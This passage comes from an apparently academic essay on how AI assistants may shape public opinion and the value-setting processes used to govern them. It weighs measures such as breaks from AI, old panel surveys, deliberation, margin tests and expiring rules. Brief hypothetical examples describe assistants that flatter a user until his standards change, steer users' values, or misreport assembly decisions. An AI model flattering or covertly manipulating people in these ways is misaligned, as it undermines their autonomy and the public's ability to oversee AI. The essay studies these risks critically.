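Recommender systems were already opaque in this way. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment that changed which posts 689,003 Facebook users saw and found a shift in the emotions they expressed. The users did not know about the experiment, and outsiders would have found it very hard to detect.

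In other respects, assistants are easier to study than older persuaders. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question 10,000 times with one word changed, which would be impossible with a priest. Landemore adds that interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, may allow some further scrutiny. The difference in opacity is therefore also one of degree, and much of it depends on what developers let outsiders see.

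#### A stake in the answer

Institutions with an interest in the outcome influenced public decisions before AI did. When the Leveson Inquiry into the conduct of the British press reported in 2012, many people learned about the proposed rules for newspapers from newspapers. Most of the large papers opposed the plan for an officially recognised regulator, and most never joined one. Churches have similarly influenced voters on church schools, and political parties write the election laws under which they compete.

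The newspapers' conflict of interest was also a problem, and it does not make a new one acceptable. British readers could at least hear about the inquiry from broadcasters, which had less to lose from rules for newspapers. People who want to know about rules for AI assistants can still consult journalists and libraries. If they come to rely on assistants for this information too, they will be worse off than the newspaper readers, who had another source.

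#### Retraining on the result

Schooling also creates a feedback loop. Governments decide what children learn, and those children grow up and elect later governments. In most countries, a child who starts school at five cannot vote until 18, so the loop takes at least 13 years. In that time the child will probably encounter teachers who dislike the curriculum, parents who contradict it and events that nobody planned.

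With AI, the same process can take months and involve far fewer people. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, staff reviewed the changes that an automated loop had proposed, as a government reviews a curriculum, but no one had the role of the teacher who is reluctant to teach it. This too is a difference of degree, in how long the process takes and how many people can interrupt it.

#### When a difference of degree changes the verdict

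Each of these features has a precedent, but no precedent had all six. The BBC reached most of its country but broadcast the same thing to everyone. Canvassers tailored their arguments, but they were numerous and worked for rival parties. Schools had a feedback loop, but it was slow. People could counter each of these influences partly because it lacked features the others had, whereas a widely used assistant may have all six.

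A difference in degree can also matter without a difference in kind. In the lock-in model, a slight increase in how much people and the AI trust each other can decide whether the influence of old evidence fades or keeps growing, which determines whether the group can correct its mistakes. No one knows whether such a threshold exists for real assistants or, if it does, which side of it they are on.

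The third premise is probably right that AI influence is not a new kind of thing, but it does not follow that we should judge it the same way as earlier influences. The parity argument still supports the weaker conclusion that legitimacy depends on how people can check influence. Checks that were good enough for newspapers and schools may not be good enough for AI assistants.

### If people are content with how they were influenced

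A critic may object that reflexivity is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an assistant gradually makes its users fond of being told what to think. They can contest the rule that allows this at an annual assembly, but nobody does. The system seems legitimate by Disch's standard, although the assistant's influence may be why nobody objects. Fossen explains that theorists who hold that politicians shape voters' preferences cannot use those preferences as an independent benchmark. A standard that relies on people's objections appears to have the same weakness.

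Part of the reply is that reflexivity concerns whether people can contest a view, not whether they are happy with it, so a lack of objections is not enough to pass the test. An investigator could ask whether users ever hear a serious case against the rule, whether anyone has the money and time to organise opposition, and whether any assembly has ever reversed a decision. If a hundred assemblies have met and none has changed anything, that should make people more suspicious.

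Fossen's own argument suggests a further reply. He distinguishes two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents her client in court, which is a relation between lawyer and client. In her closing statement she may also represent him *as* an innocent bystander, which is a relation between the statement, the client, and the description of him. The client exists whatever she says about him, and the description can be wrong. Fossen concludes that representatives can help form a group's identity and still have a duty to respond to its members.

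This matters for AI because people have circumstances as well as opinions. A developer might describe its users as content with their voice assistant, and nearly all of them might agree. But a deaf man whose speech the assistant cannot understand still can't use it to call a taxi. His difficulty does not depend on how anyone describes him, and it gives him something to object to.

The reply is weaker when the influence leaves no such trace. Colin, whose assistant flattered him until his idea of a good adviser changed, can't point to anything he has lost. A defender of reflexivity needs at least one standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone objects to say that something went wrong in his case, such as a rule against flattery that makes people less willing to think. Disch's standard would then no longer be purely procedural. I think defenders should accept this, since most people already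 believe that some ways of changing minds are wrong even when they work.

### Five standards, and who would apply them

Kanwal and Tran's five limits on AI influence are standards of this kind. Like defenders of the parity argument, Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already shape some preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and campaigns against smoking. Each limit leaves something for someone to decide.

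| Standard | What it asks | What somebody has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI does not set a person's wants, goals, commitments and values too much against each other | How much conflict is too much |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of what happened when looking back | When to ask |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay near where they would otherwise have gone | What "otherwise" means, and how near |
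| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind the preferences do not become less accurate on average | What counts as good evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what a person wants, the more it protects that person's future options | Which options matter |

Inner coherence applies to cases like a man who works such long hours to support his family that he hardly sees them. An assistant might help him find a job that serves his family better. But the formal version only measures how far his preferences conflict, so an assistant could also satisfy it by persuading him that family never mattered much, and he would probably be content with the result.

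Bounded influence has the most mathematical detail. Let θ*ₜ* be a person's preferences at time *t*, let π be the AI's policy, and let π₀ be a baseline policy for comparison. The gap between them is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θ*ₜ* | π], E[θ*ₜ* | π₀])

Here E is an average over everything that might happen, and *d* measures distance. The gap must never exceed δ, and its sum over time must not exceed a budget *B*.

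Suppose that an assistant moves a woman's view by 12 points on a 100-point scale, and that 40% of the effect survives each month. The monthly gaps are 12, 4.8, 1.92 and so on, which add up to 20. A second assistant moves her view by only 2 points, but permanently. If the total of the monthly gaps is limited to 25, the first assistant never exceeds the limit, while the second exceeds it in the thirteenth month. This seems sensible for value-setting, where lasting influence matters most, although a strict enough limit on the gap in any one month would still rule out the first assistant.

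The formula also doesn't measure influence that averages out to zero. If an assistant is equally likely to push her ten points up or ten points down, her average position doesn't change, so the gap is zero. But the assistant still has a great deal of control, like the AI that reported the opposite of every assembly's decision without biasing the average.

#### Who would do the measuring

Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits or the baseline, or say who would apply the standards. In their model, the AI system has to infer a person's preferences and beliefs from what the person says and does, because nobody can observe them directly. If the developer relied on those estimates, it would be using its own system to measure how much that system had influenced people, and the developer has an interest in the result.

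Users could apply the standards to themselves, but participants in the persuasion experiments were very bad at noticing when a persuader had misled them. An assembly could choose the limits, but its members might have got their ideas about how much influence is acceptable from assistants, like the woman who learned from a chatbot that chatbots should challenge people. Outside researchers or a regulator could measure the influence if they had access to the conversations and to earlier versions of the model.

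None of these is sufficient alone, but they can do different jobs. An assembly could decide how much influence to allow while outsiders measure how much there is. The developer would do neither, so it could not certify its own influence as acceptable. The circularity would remain, because the assembly would still consist of people who use AI. Kanwal and Tran also think requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which is a reason to begin with the most popular assistants.

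The standards themselves were prepared with some use of AI. Kanwal and Tran disclose that they used GPT-5 to improve their writing style and for "content enhancement". They say they reviewed the result and take responsibility for it.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They cannot take it apart in dry dock and start again with sound timber, so they stand on some planks while they replace others. Neurath was writing about science, where researchers test each statement using other statements and any statement may later be revised.

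The parity argument applies much the same idea to a public that uses AI. Members of an assembly can question what assistants have taught them about medicine while relying on their views about fairness, then question those views later. This kind of circle is tolerable as long as people can replace every part in turn. If one part is exempt, everything else has to fit it permanently.

The United States Constitution has a part of this kind. Americans can amend nearly all of it, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Women won the vote through an ordinary amendment, but such an amendment cannot give Californians equal weight in the Senate unless the smaller states agree.

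The parts of AI-assisted value-setting include the participants' opinions, the wording of the questions, the model that summarises the answers, the organiser, the method of counting and the decision to adopt the result. Participants can change their opinions, and organisers can replace the model. Developers have usually kept the decision to adopt the result for themselves, as OpenAI did in 2025. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from a handful of outside experts and from the model itself. The members of the public who took part in 2023 had no way to insist on a say.

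Anyone who defends these processes with Neurath's ship has to object to how developers run them, because the developer's control over what happens to the public's answer is exempt from revision. People can't remove AI's past influence on their views, but a law or a binding agreement could take that control away from the developer.

Being able to replace every part may not be enough. If a carpenter cuts each new plank to fit its warped neighbours, the ship can stay bent even after every plank has been replaced. Similarly, successive assemblies could revise every rule and still keep a bias that AI assistants had given to all of them. In the small model of the loop, AI's influence stayed bounded only while people kept learning from something that did not depend on AI.

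The sea tests the sailors' work, because a bad joint leaks whatever the crew believes about it. Some rules for assistants can be tested in a similar way. If patients misread an assistant's answers and stop their treatment, their doctors will eventually notice. But whether an assistant should argue with people who haven't asked it to is partly a matter of taste, and if assistants slowly changed that taste, there might be no failure for anyone to notice.

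## Measures that address views formed before the process begins

An organiser cannot undo the years of AI use that came before an assembly, but can try to estimate how much it changed members' views, or weaken its effect before the vote. Researchers have tested few such measures against chatbot influence, so the closest evidence comes mostly from experiments on social media, newspaper articles and public meetings.

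### Comparing heavy users with light users

The easiest measure is to record how much each member uses AI and check whether heavy users voted differently. Suppose that 600 members of the invented assembly use an assistant every day and 400 rarely or never do. If 63% of the heavy users and 45.5% of the light users supported the proposal, it received 378 + 182 = 560 votes. An analyst might treat the light users as a sample of the public without AI and conclude that without assistants the proposal would have lost by 545 votes to 455.

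But the same figures could arise if assistants had changed nobody's vote. Suppose that 70% of members under 45 and 35% of older members support the proposal, whatever technology they use. If 480 heavy users and 120 light users are under 45, the two groups will vote exactly as above, and the 17.5-point gap will come entirely from age.

Light users tend to be older. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in early 2025, 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those 65 and over. About half of college graduates had used it, but only 18% of people with no education beyond high school. Use has grown since then, so these gaps may have narrowed.

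Analysts can adjust for age and education more easily than for attitudes to AI. Some people avoid assistants because they distrust them, and that distrust could also affect how they vote. It is also not obvious how their views will differ from those of users. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that heavier users of AI rated protection from harm higher, although they had expected that people with little experience of AI might be more sceptical and want more protection.

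Light users also live among heavy users. If assistants had raised support for the proposal by ten points among their users, and by the same amount among everyone else through friends, teachers and newspapers, the comparison would show no effect, even though 100 of the 1,000 votes would depend on AI. The gap between the two groups can therefore be larger or smaller than AI's actual effect, and there is no way to tell which from the voting figures.

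Records of AI use are still worth having, as long as they are accurate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after the break ended, these people reported using AI much less than a control group did. But among the participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. This discrepancy is a reason to ask for records as well as recollections, though it doesn't prove that anyone misremembered, because fewer people shared records than answered the survey.

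The study also found that the break reduced loneliness more among people who had held an account for longer, while daily time spent with AI made no detectable difference. If opinions follow the same pattern, an organiser who asked only about daily use would miss the more important variable, how long participants have held an account.

### Surveys from before chatbots

Old surveys can serve as a baseline, though they are a poor substitute for asking people now. The best ones interview the same people repeatedly. The German Socio-Economic Panel, for example, has interviewed many of the same households every year since 1984, so researchers can see what people thought before they first used a chatbot.

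Suppose a survey scores how much people value being left to make up their own minds, from 0 to 100. Between 2021 and 2026, the average falls from 60 to 52 among people who became heavy users of assistants, and from 65 to 61 among people who did not. Heavy users started lower, so a comparison made only in 2026 would show a gap of nine points. Subtracting each group's own starting point leaves a difference of four:

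(52 − 60) − (61 − 65) = −4

This method removes any difference between the groups that already existed in 2021. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without assistants, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether the groups changed in parallel before 2021. It still understates the influence if heavy users passed some of it on to the other group.

Surveys that interview new people each time are less useful but cover more countries. One of these, the World Values Survey, has begun a new wave since chatbots spread. Landemore reports that The Economist found some AI models more secular or more individualist than any society in that survey. If assistants pull their users towards their own position, countries that adopted assistants quickly should have moved further in that direction.

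A shift of this kind would still be weak evidence, since many rich countries were becoming more secular long before chatbots existed. A shift in the opposite direction would be more informative, because it would suggest that AI's influence is weaker than other causes. A pandemic, high inflation and several wars have also affected public opinion since 2019, though not equally in every country.

The old surveys have no questions about AI assistants, so researchers can use them only to look for a change in general values, such as trust in experts or respect for authority. Researchers would then have to guess how that change affected a vote on AI.

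### A period without AI

In the persuasion experiments, well over half of a chatbot's effect had usually faded after a month. An organiser could therefore ask members to stop using AI for a month before they vote. This would also prevent a developer from swaying them by changing its assistant in the final weeks.

A two-week break from AI is feasible. The 625 people in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days, or for one day in the control group. People who completed the longer break earned an extra $80, and 81% of those who stayed to the end of the study complied fully. Paying the same bonus to an assembly of 1,000 would cost at most $80,000.

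Compared with the control group, people who took the longer break became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). They also met more people in person. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an assistant. Asking people instead might expose assembly members to a wider range of opinions, though many of those people will have been using AI themselves.

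The researchers did not measure political opinions or values, and there seems to be no published experiment on how a break from chatbots affects either. Participants reported feeling more autonomous two weeks after the break, but the questionnaire measured whether people feel free in their daily lives, not whether their opinions are their own.

#### What happened when people left Facebook

The nearest evidence on how opinions are affected comes from social media. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the US presidential election. A randomly chosen 27% stayed off for six weeks and the rest for one, so the experiment measures the effect of five additional weeks.

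Leaving either platform made almost no difference to how far apart Democrats and Republicans were on political issues. Any effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction was unlikely. Leaving Facebook may have lowered Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by an estimated 1.16 percentage points, but this result narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

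People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They may have been better at recognising false stories, although that effect could have been due to chance. An assembly that gave up AI for a month might similarly arrive less informed, and its organisers would need to supply information from elsewhere.

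Willingness to take part is another problem. Of 10.6 million Facebook users who received an invitation, only 52,821, or about 0.5%, consented and were willing to deactivate. Many of the others probably never noticed the invitation, but the experiment provides little evidence about people who would have refused to deactivate. An assembly that draws its members by lot would be less representative if it excluded everyone who wouldn't give up AI.

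Allcott and colleagues also caution that if a whole population left a platform, newspapers and other sources would change their coverage. A break from AI for 1,000 members would not produce that change, because everyone they talk to would still be using it.

#### Why no change after a break proves little

An experiment on X suggests that members' opinions could stay the same during a month without AI even if AI had helped shape those opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. One feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, an algorithm chose and ordered the posts.

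Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved several opinions in a conservative direction. The share who considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points, and the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president fell by 7.4 points. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

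The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and its influence continued after it was switched off because people kept following those activists. The two groups also differed from the start. For instance, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a degree. The contrast remained after adjustment for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out the effect of unmeasured traits, such as a stronger desire for control.

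If the researchers had only switched the algorithm off, they might have concluded that it didn't affect opinion. An organiser who relied on a month's break from AI assistants could make the same mistake about them. During the break, a participant might keep reading a newsletter that a chatbot recommended, or still divide a subject into the headings it once gave her.

### Hearing the other side in person

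Deliberation instead adds a competing influence without removing the old one. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read one of two articles, which presented a proposal to limit political donations as a question of either free speech or the power of special interests. Their opinions differed depending on which article they had read.

Some participants then discussed the issue in small groups. Discussion left an article's influence intact when everyone in the group had read that article, but removed it when some members had read the other article and knew its way of looking at the question.

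Views formed before the process begins are a serious difficulty if most members have used assistants with a similar lean, because their discussion would resemble one among people who had all read the same article. The organisers would have to bring in the opposing case from outside. They could invite critics and supporters of the rule to give evidence in person, and ask each side to check that the briefing material is fair. They would also need to know which way the assistants lean, or they might strengthen the influence they hoped to counter.

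Deliberation can move opinions far enough. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. In a 1994 British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to cut crime fell from 57% to 38%. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 event for 523 American voters, in which Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live legally in the US fell from 79% to 40%.

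These are among the larger shifts, but they exceed most of those chatbots have produced in experiments. However, they took place before anyone had used a chatbot. The British participants' views shifted by 19 points with no AI influence to correct, so an assembly whose views shift by the same amount may have learned something about prisons without correcting any AI influence.

A better test would compare two assemblies drawn by lot from the same public. Both would receive the same factual briefing, but only one would hear a strong case against whatever popular assistants tend to say about the rule. If support for the rule fell much further in that assembly, its members had probably supported the rule because they had not heard that case. The test would not show whether AI or something else had kept them from hearing it.

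Members can also examine their own views before they meet. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute DemocracyNext, recommends tools that prompt participants to set out their values and that point out tensions in their reasoning, and contrasts these with chatbots that infer a person's position from demographic data. A member who writes down why she wants an argumentative assistant might notice that her only reason is that her assistant suggested it. Some of these tools are themselves AI systems, so an organiser who wants to limit AI influence would do better to use a printed list of questions.

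### The margin test

Organisers can also calculate how much influence it would have taken to change the result. Suppose that some supporters of a proposal would have voted against it without AI. If *Y* members vote for it and *N* against, the number of such supporters needed for a tie is

(*Y* − *N*) / 2

and their share of all supporters is (*Y* − *N*) / 2*Y*.

| Vote | Supporters who must owe their vote to AI for a tie | Share of supporters |
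|---|---|---|
| 510 to 490 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 560 to 440 | 60 | 10.7% |
| 667 to 333 | 167 | 25.0% |
| 700 to 300 | 200 | 28.6% |
| 900 to 100 | 400 | 44.4% |

One more such supporter would reverse the result. These figures apply if AI gained the proposal votes and lost it none. If AI also led some opponents to vote against it, changing the result would take more such supporters. It would take twice as many if, without AI, the supporters would have abstained instead of voting against.

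#### Comparing the margin with measured effects

If leaving Facebook changed votes as much as estimated, it would change about 12 votes in 1,000, far too few to overturn a 560 to 440 vote. The two shifts on X would amount to 55 and 74 votes, one below and one above the 60 needed for a tie. The largest shift in stated votes after a conversation with a chatbot, in Canada, would amount to 72 votes that day but perhaps only 24 a month later. All of these are far below the 200 needed to tie a 700 to 300 vote.

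The comparison is approximate. The X figures concern opinions, not votes, and a ten-point rise on the scale Hackenburg and colleagues used doesn't mean 10% of people changed sides. If most people began far from the midpoint, hardly any may have crossed it.

A strong majority is also a weaker safeguard if members were persuaded recently. In the 2026 experiments on UK policy, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after an AI argued for it. Suppose all 1,000 members had such a conversation on the morning of the vote. At that rate, 277 of a proposal's 577 opponents would switch, and a proposal that had 423 supporters before the conversations would win by 700 to 300.

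Some of those people might have changed their answers anyway, and most of the effect would soon fade. In the longest follow-up, about 15% of the average effect on opinion remained after five to ten months. If changed votes revert at the same rate, about 7% of the original opponents would still be supporters. A vote of 560 to 440 would then include about 33 votes that depended on AI, too few to produce a tie if they switched back. So the margin test works better after a period without AI, though the break cannot remove older influence.

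#### What the margin misses

The measured effects come from weeks of exposure at most, so they leave out influence that builds up over years. If assistants made people two percentage points more likely to support a proposal each year, and none of that wore off, support would rise by 200 votes in 1,000 over ten years. A 700 to 300 majority for the proposal would then have been a tie without the assistants' influence. An effect this small would also be hard to detect in any one year.

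A large margin does not protect against influence on which options people think of. Suppose the assembly votes 700 to 300 to let assistants argue with their users, with silence as the only alternative. If 600 members would have preferred, as Joan once did, an assistant that asks permission first, the assembly has adopted a rule that most of its members would have rejected had they considered that option. This can happen even if AI did not change any votes between the two options on the ballot.

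This may be a considerable risk if people use the same few assistants to explore a subject. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that asking a model what the future could look like may narrow the range of futures people imagine while seeming to widen it. Landemore reports that an investigation by The Economist also found that models tend to compress the world's moral diversity.

Organisers could look for this narrowing by asking two randomly chosen groups, one with an AI assistant and one without, to list possible rules before the agenda is fixed. If the group without an assistant regularly produced kinds of proposal that the other did not, the organisers would have evidence of narrowing and could add the missing proposals to the ballot. They would still miss any option that assistants' earlier influence had kept both groups from considering. They might find a few of those in older laws, novels and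 foreign practice.

### Rules that expire

When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to win again to keep it. This limits how long a mistake can last and gives people a chance to reconsider a decision they might otherwise never revisit.

American laws with expiry dates have had mixed results. A ten-year federal ban on certain assault weapons took effect in 1994, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. The Patriot Act of 2001 included 16 surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date therefore guarantees that lawmakers will decide again, but not that they will be more sceptical when they do.

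When a rule about AI comes up for renewal, the second vote is not an independent check on the first, because the public has spent longer with AI assistants by then. The rule may even have made its own renewal more likely. For example, if a rule allows assistants to be argumentative, people keep hearing arguments from them while it is in force.

A trial could measure that effect. The rule would apply for three years in half of a country's regions, chosen at random, and then every region would vote on it. If support was 70% where the rule had applied and 55% elsewhere, living under the rule had raised support by about 15 points. The trial would therefore show how much of people's acceptance of the rule came from the rule itself, which matters under Williams's principle and which a vote without the trial could not show. The added support would not necessarily be worthless, because people might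 have found that argumentative assistants help them.

An expiry date protects the public better on a rule that permits an assistant to do something than on one that restricts it. If a vote to renew the rule fails, the developer loses the permission if the rule was a permission, but gains freedom if it was a restriction, as gun makers did when the US assault weapons ban expired in 2004. If organisers put an expiry date on every rule, developers could wait for the restrictions to run out.

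### Which kinds of independence the measures serve

No measure removes all of AI's influence on members. A break from AI temporarily stops only their own use of it.

These measures do more to support counterfactual independence. Repeated surveys of the same people can give a rough estimate of how far assistants have changed individual opinions, and the margin test shows whether a change of that size could have altered the result. Comparing heavy and light users adds little unless researchers also know what both groups thought earlier. Deliberation may weaken an influence without revealing how anyone would have voted if that influence had been absent.

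The most useful record for checking independence from the interested party is which company's assistant each member uses. If 500 of the 560 supporters used the product that the rule governs, the organisers should know this before announcing the result, even though those users may have chosen it because they already liked being challenged. A break would stop the developer from influencing members directly in the weeks before the vote, and expiring permissions would keep it from relying indefinitely on one favourable result.

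Keeping participants independent of each other requires different measures, and it matters because a large majority can share the same mistake. Discussion with well-chosen opponents gives participants other sources to rely on, but it also lets them influence each other. Organisers can limit this influence by having many small groups meet separately, with different speakers, and by counting the votes only at the end.

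Using old survey answers comes closest to a process that AI cannot steer. A chatbot today cannot change an answer given in 2019, although it can still influence whoever applies that answer to a new question. Rules that expire have the opposite effect, because each renewal gives a later assistant another chance to affect the outcome.
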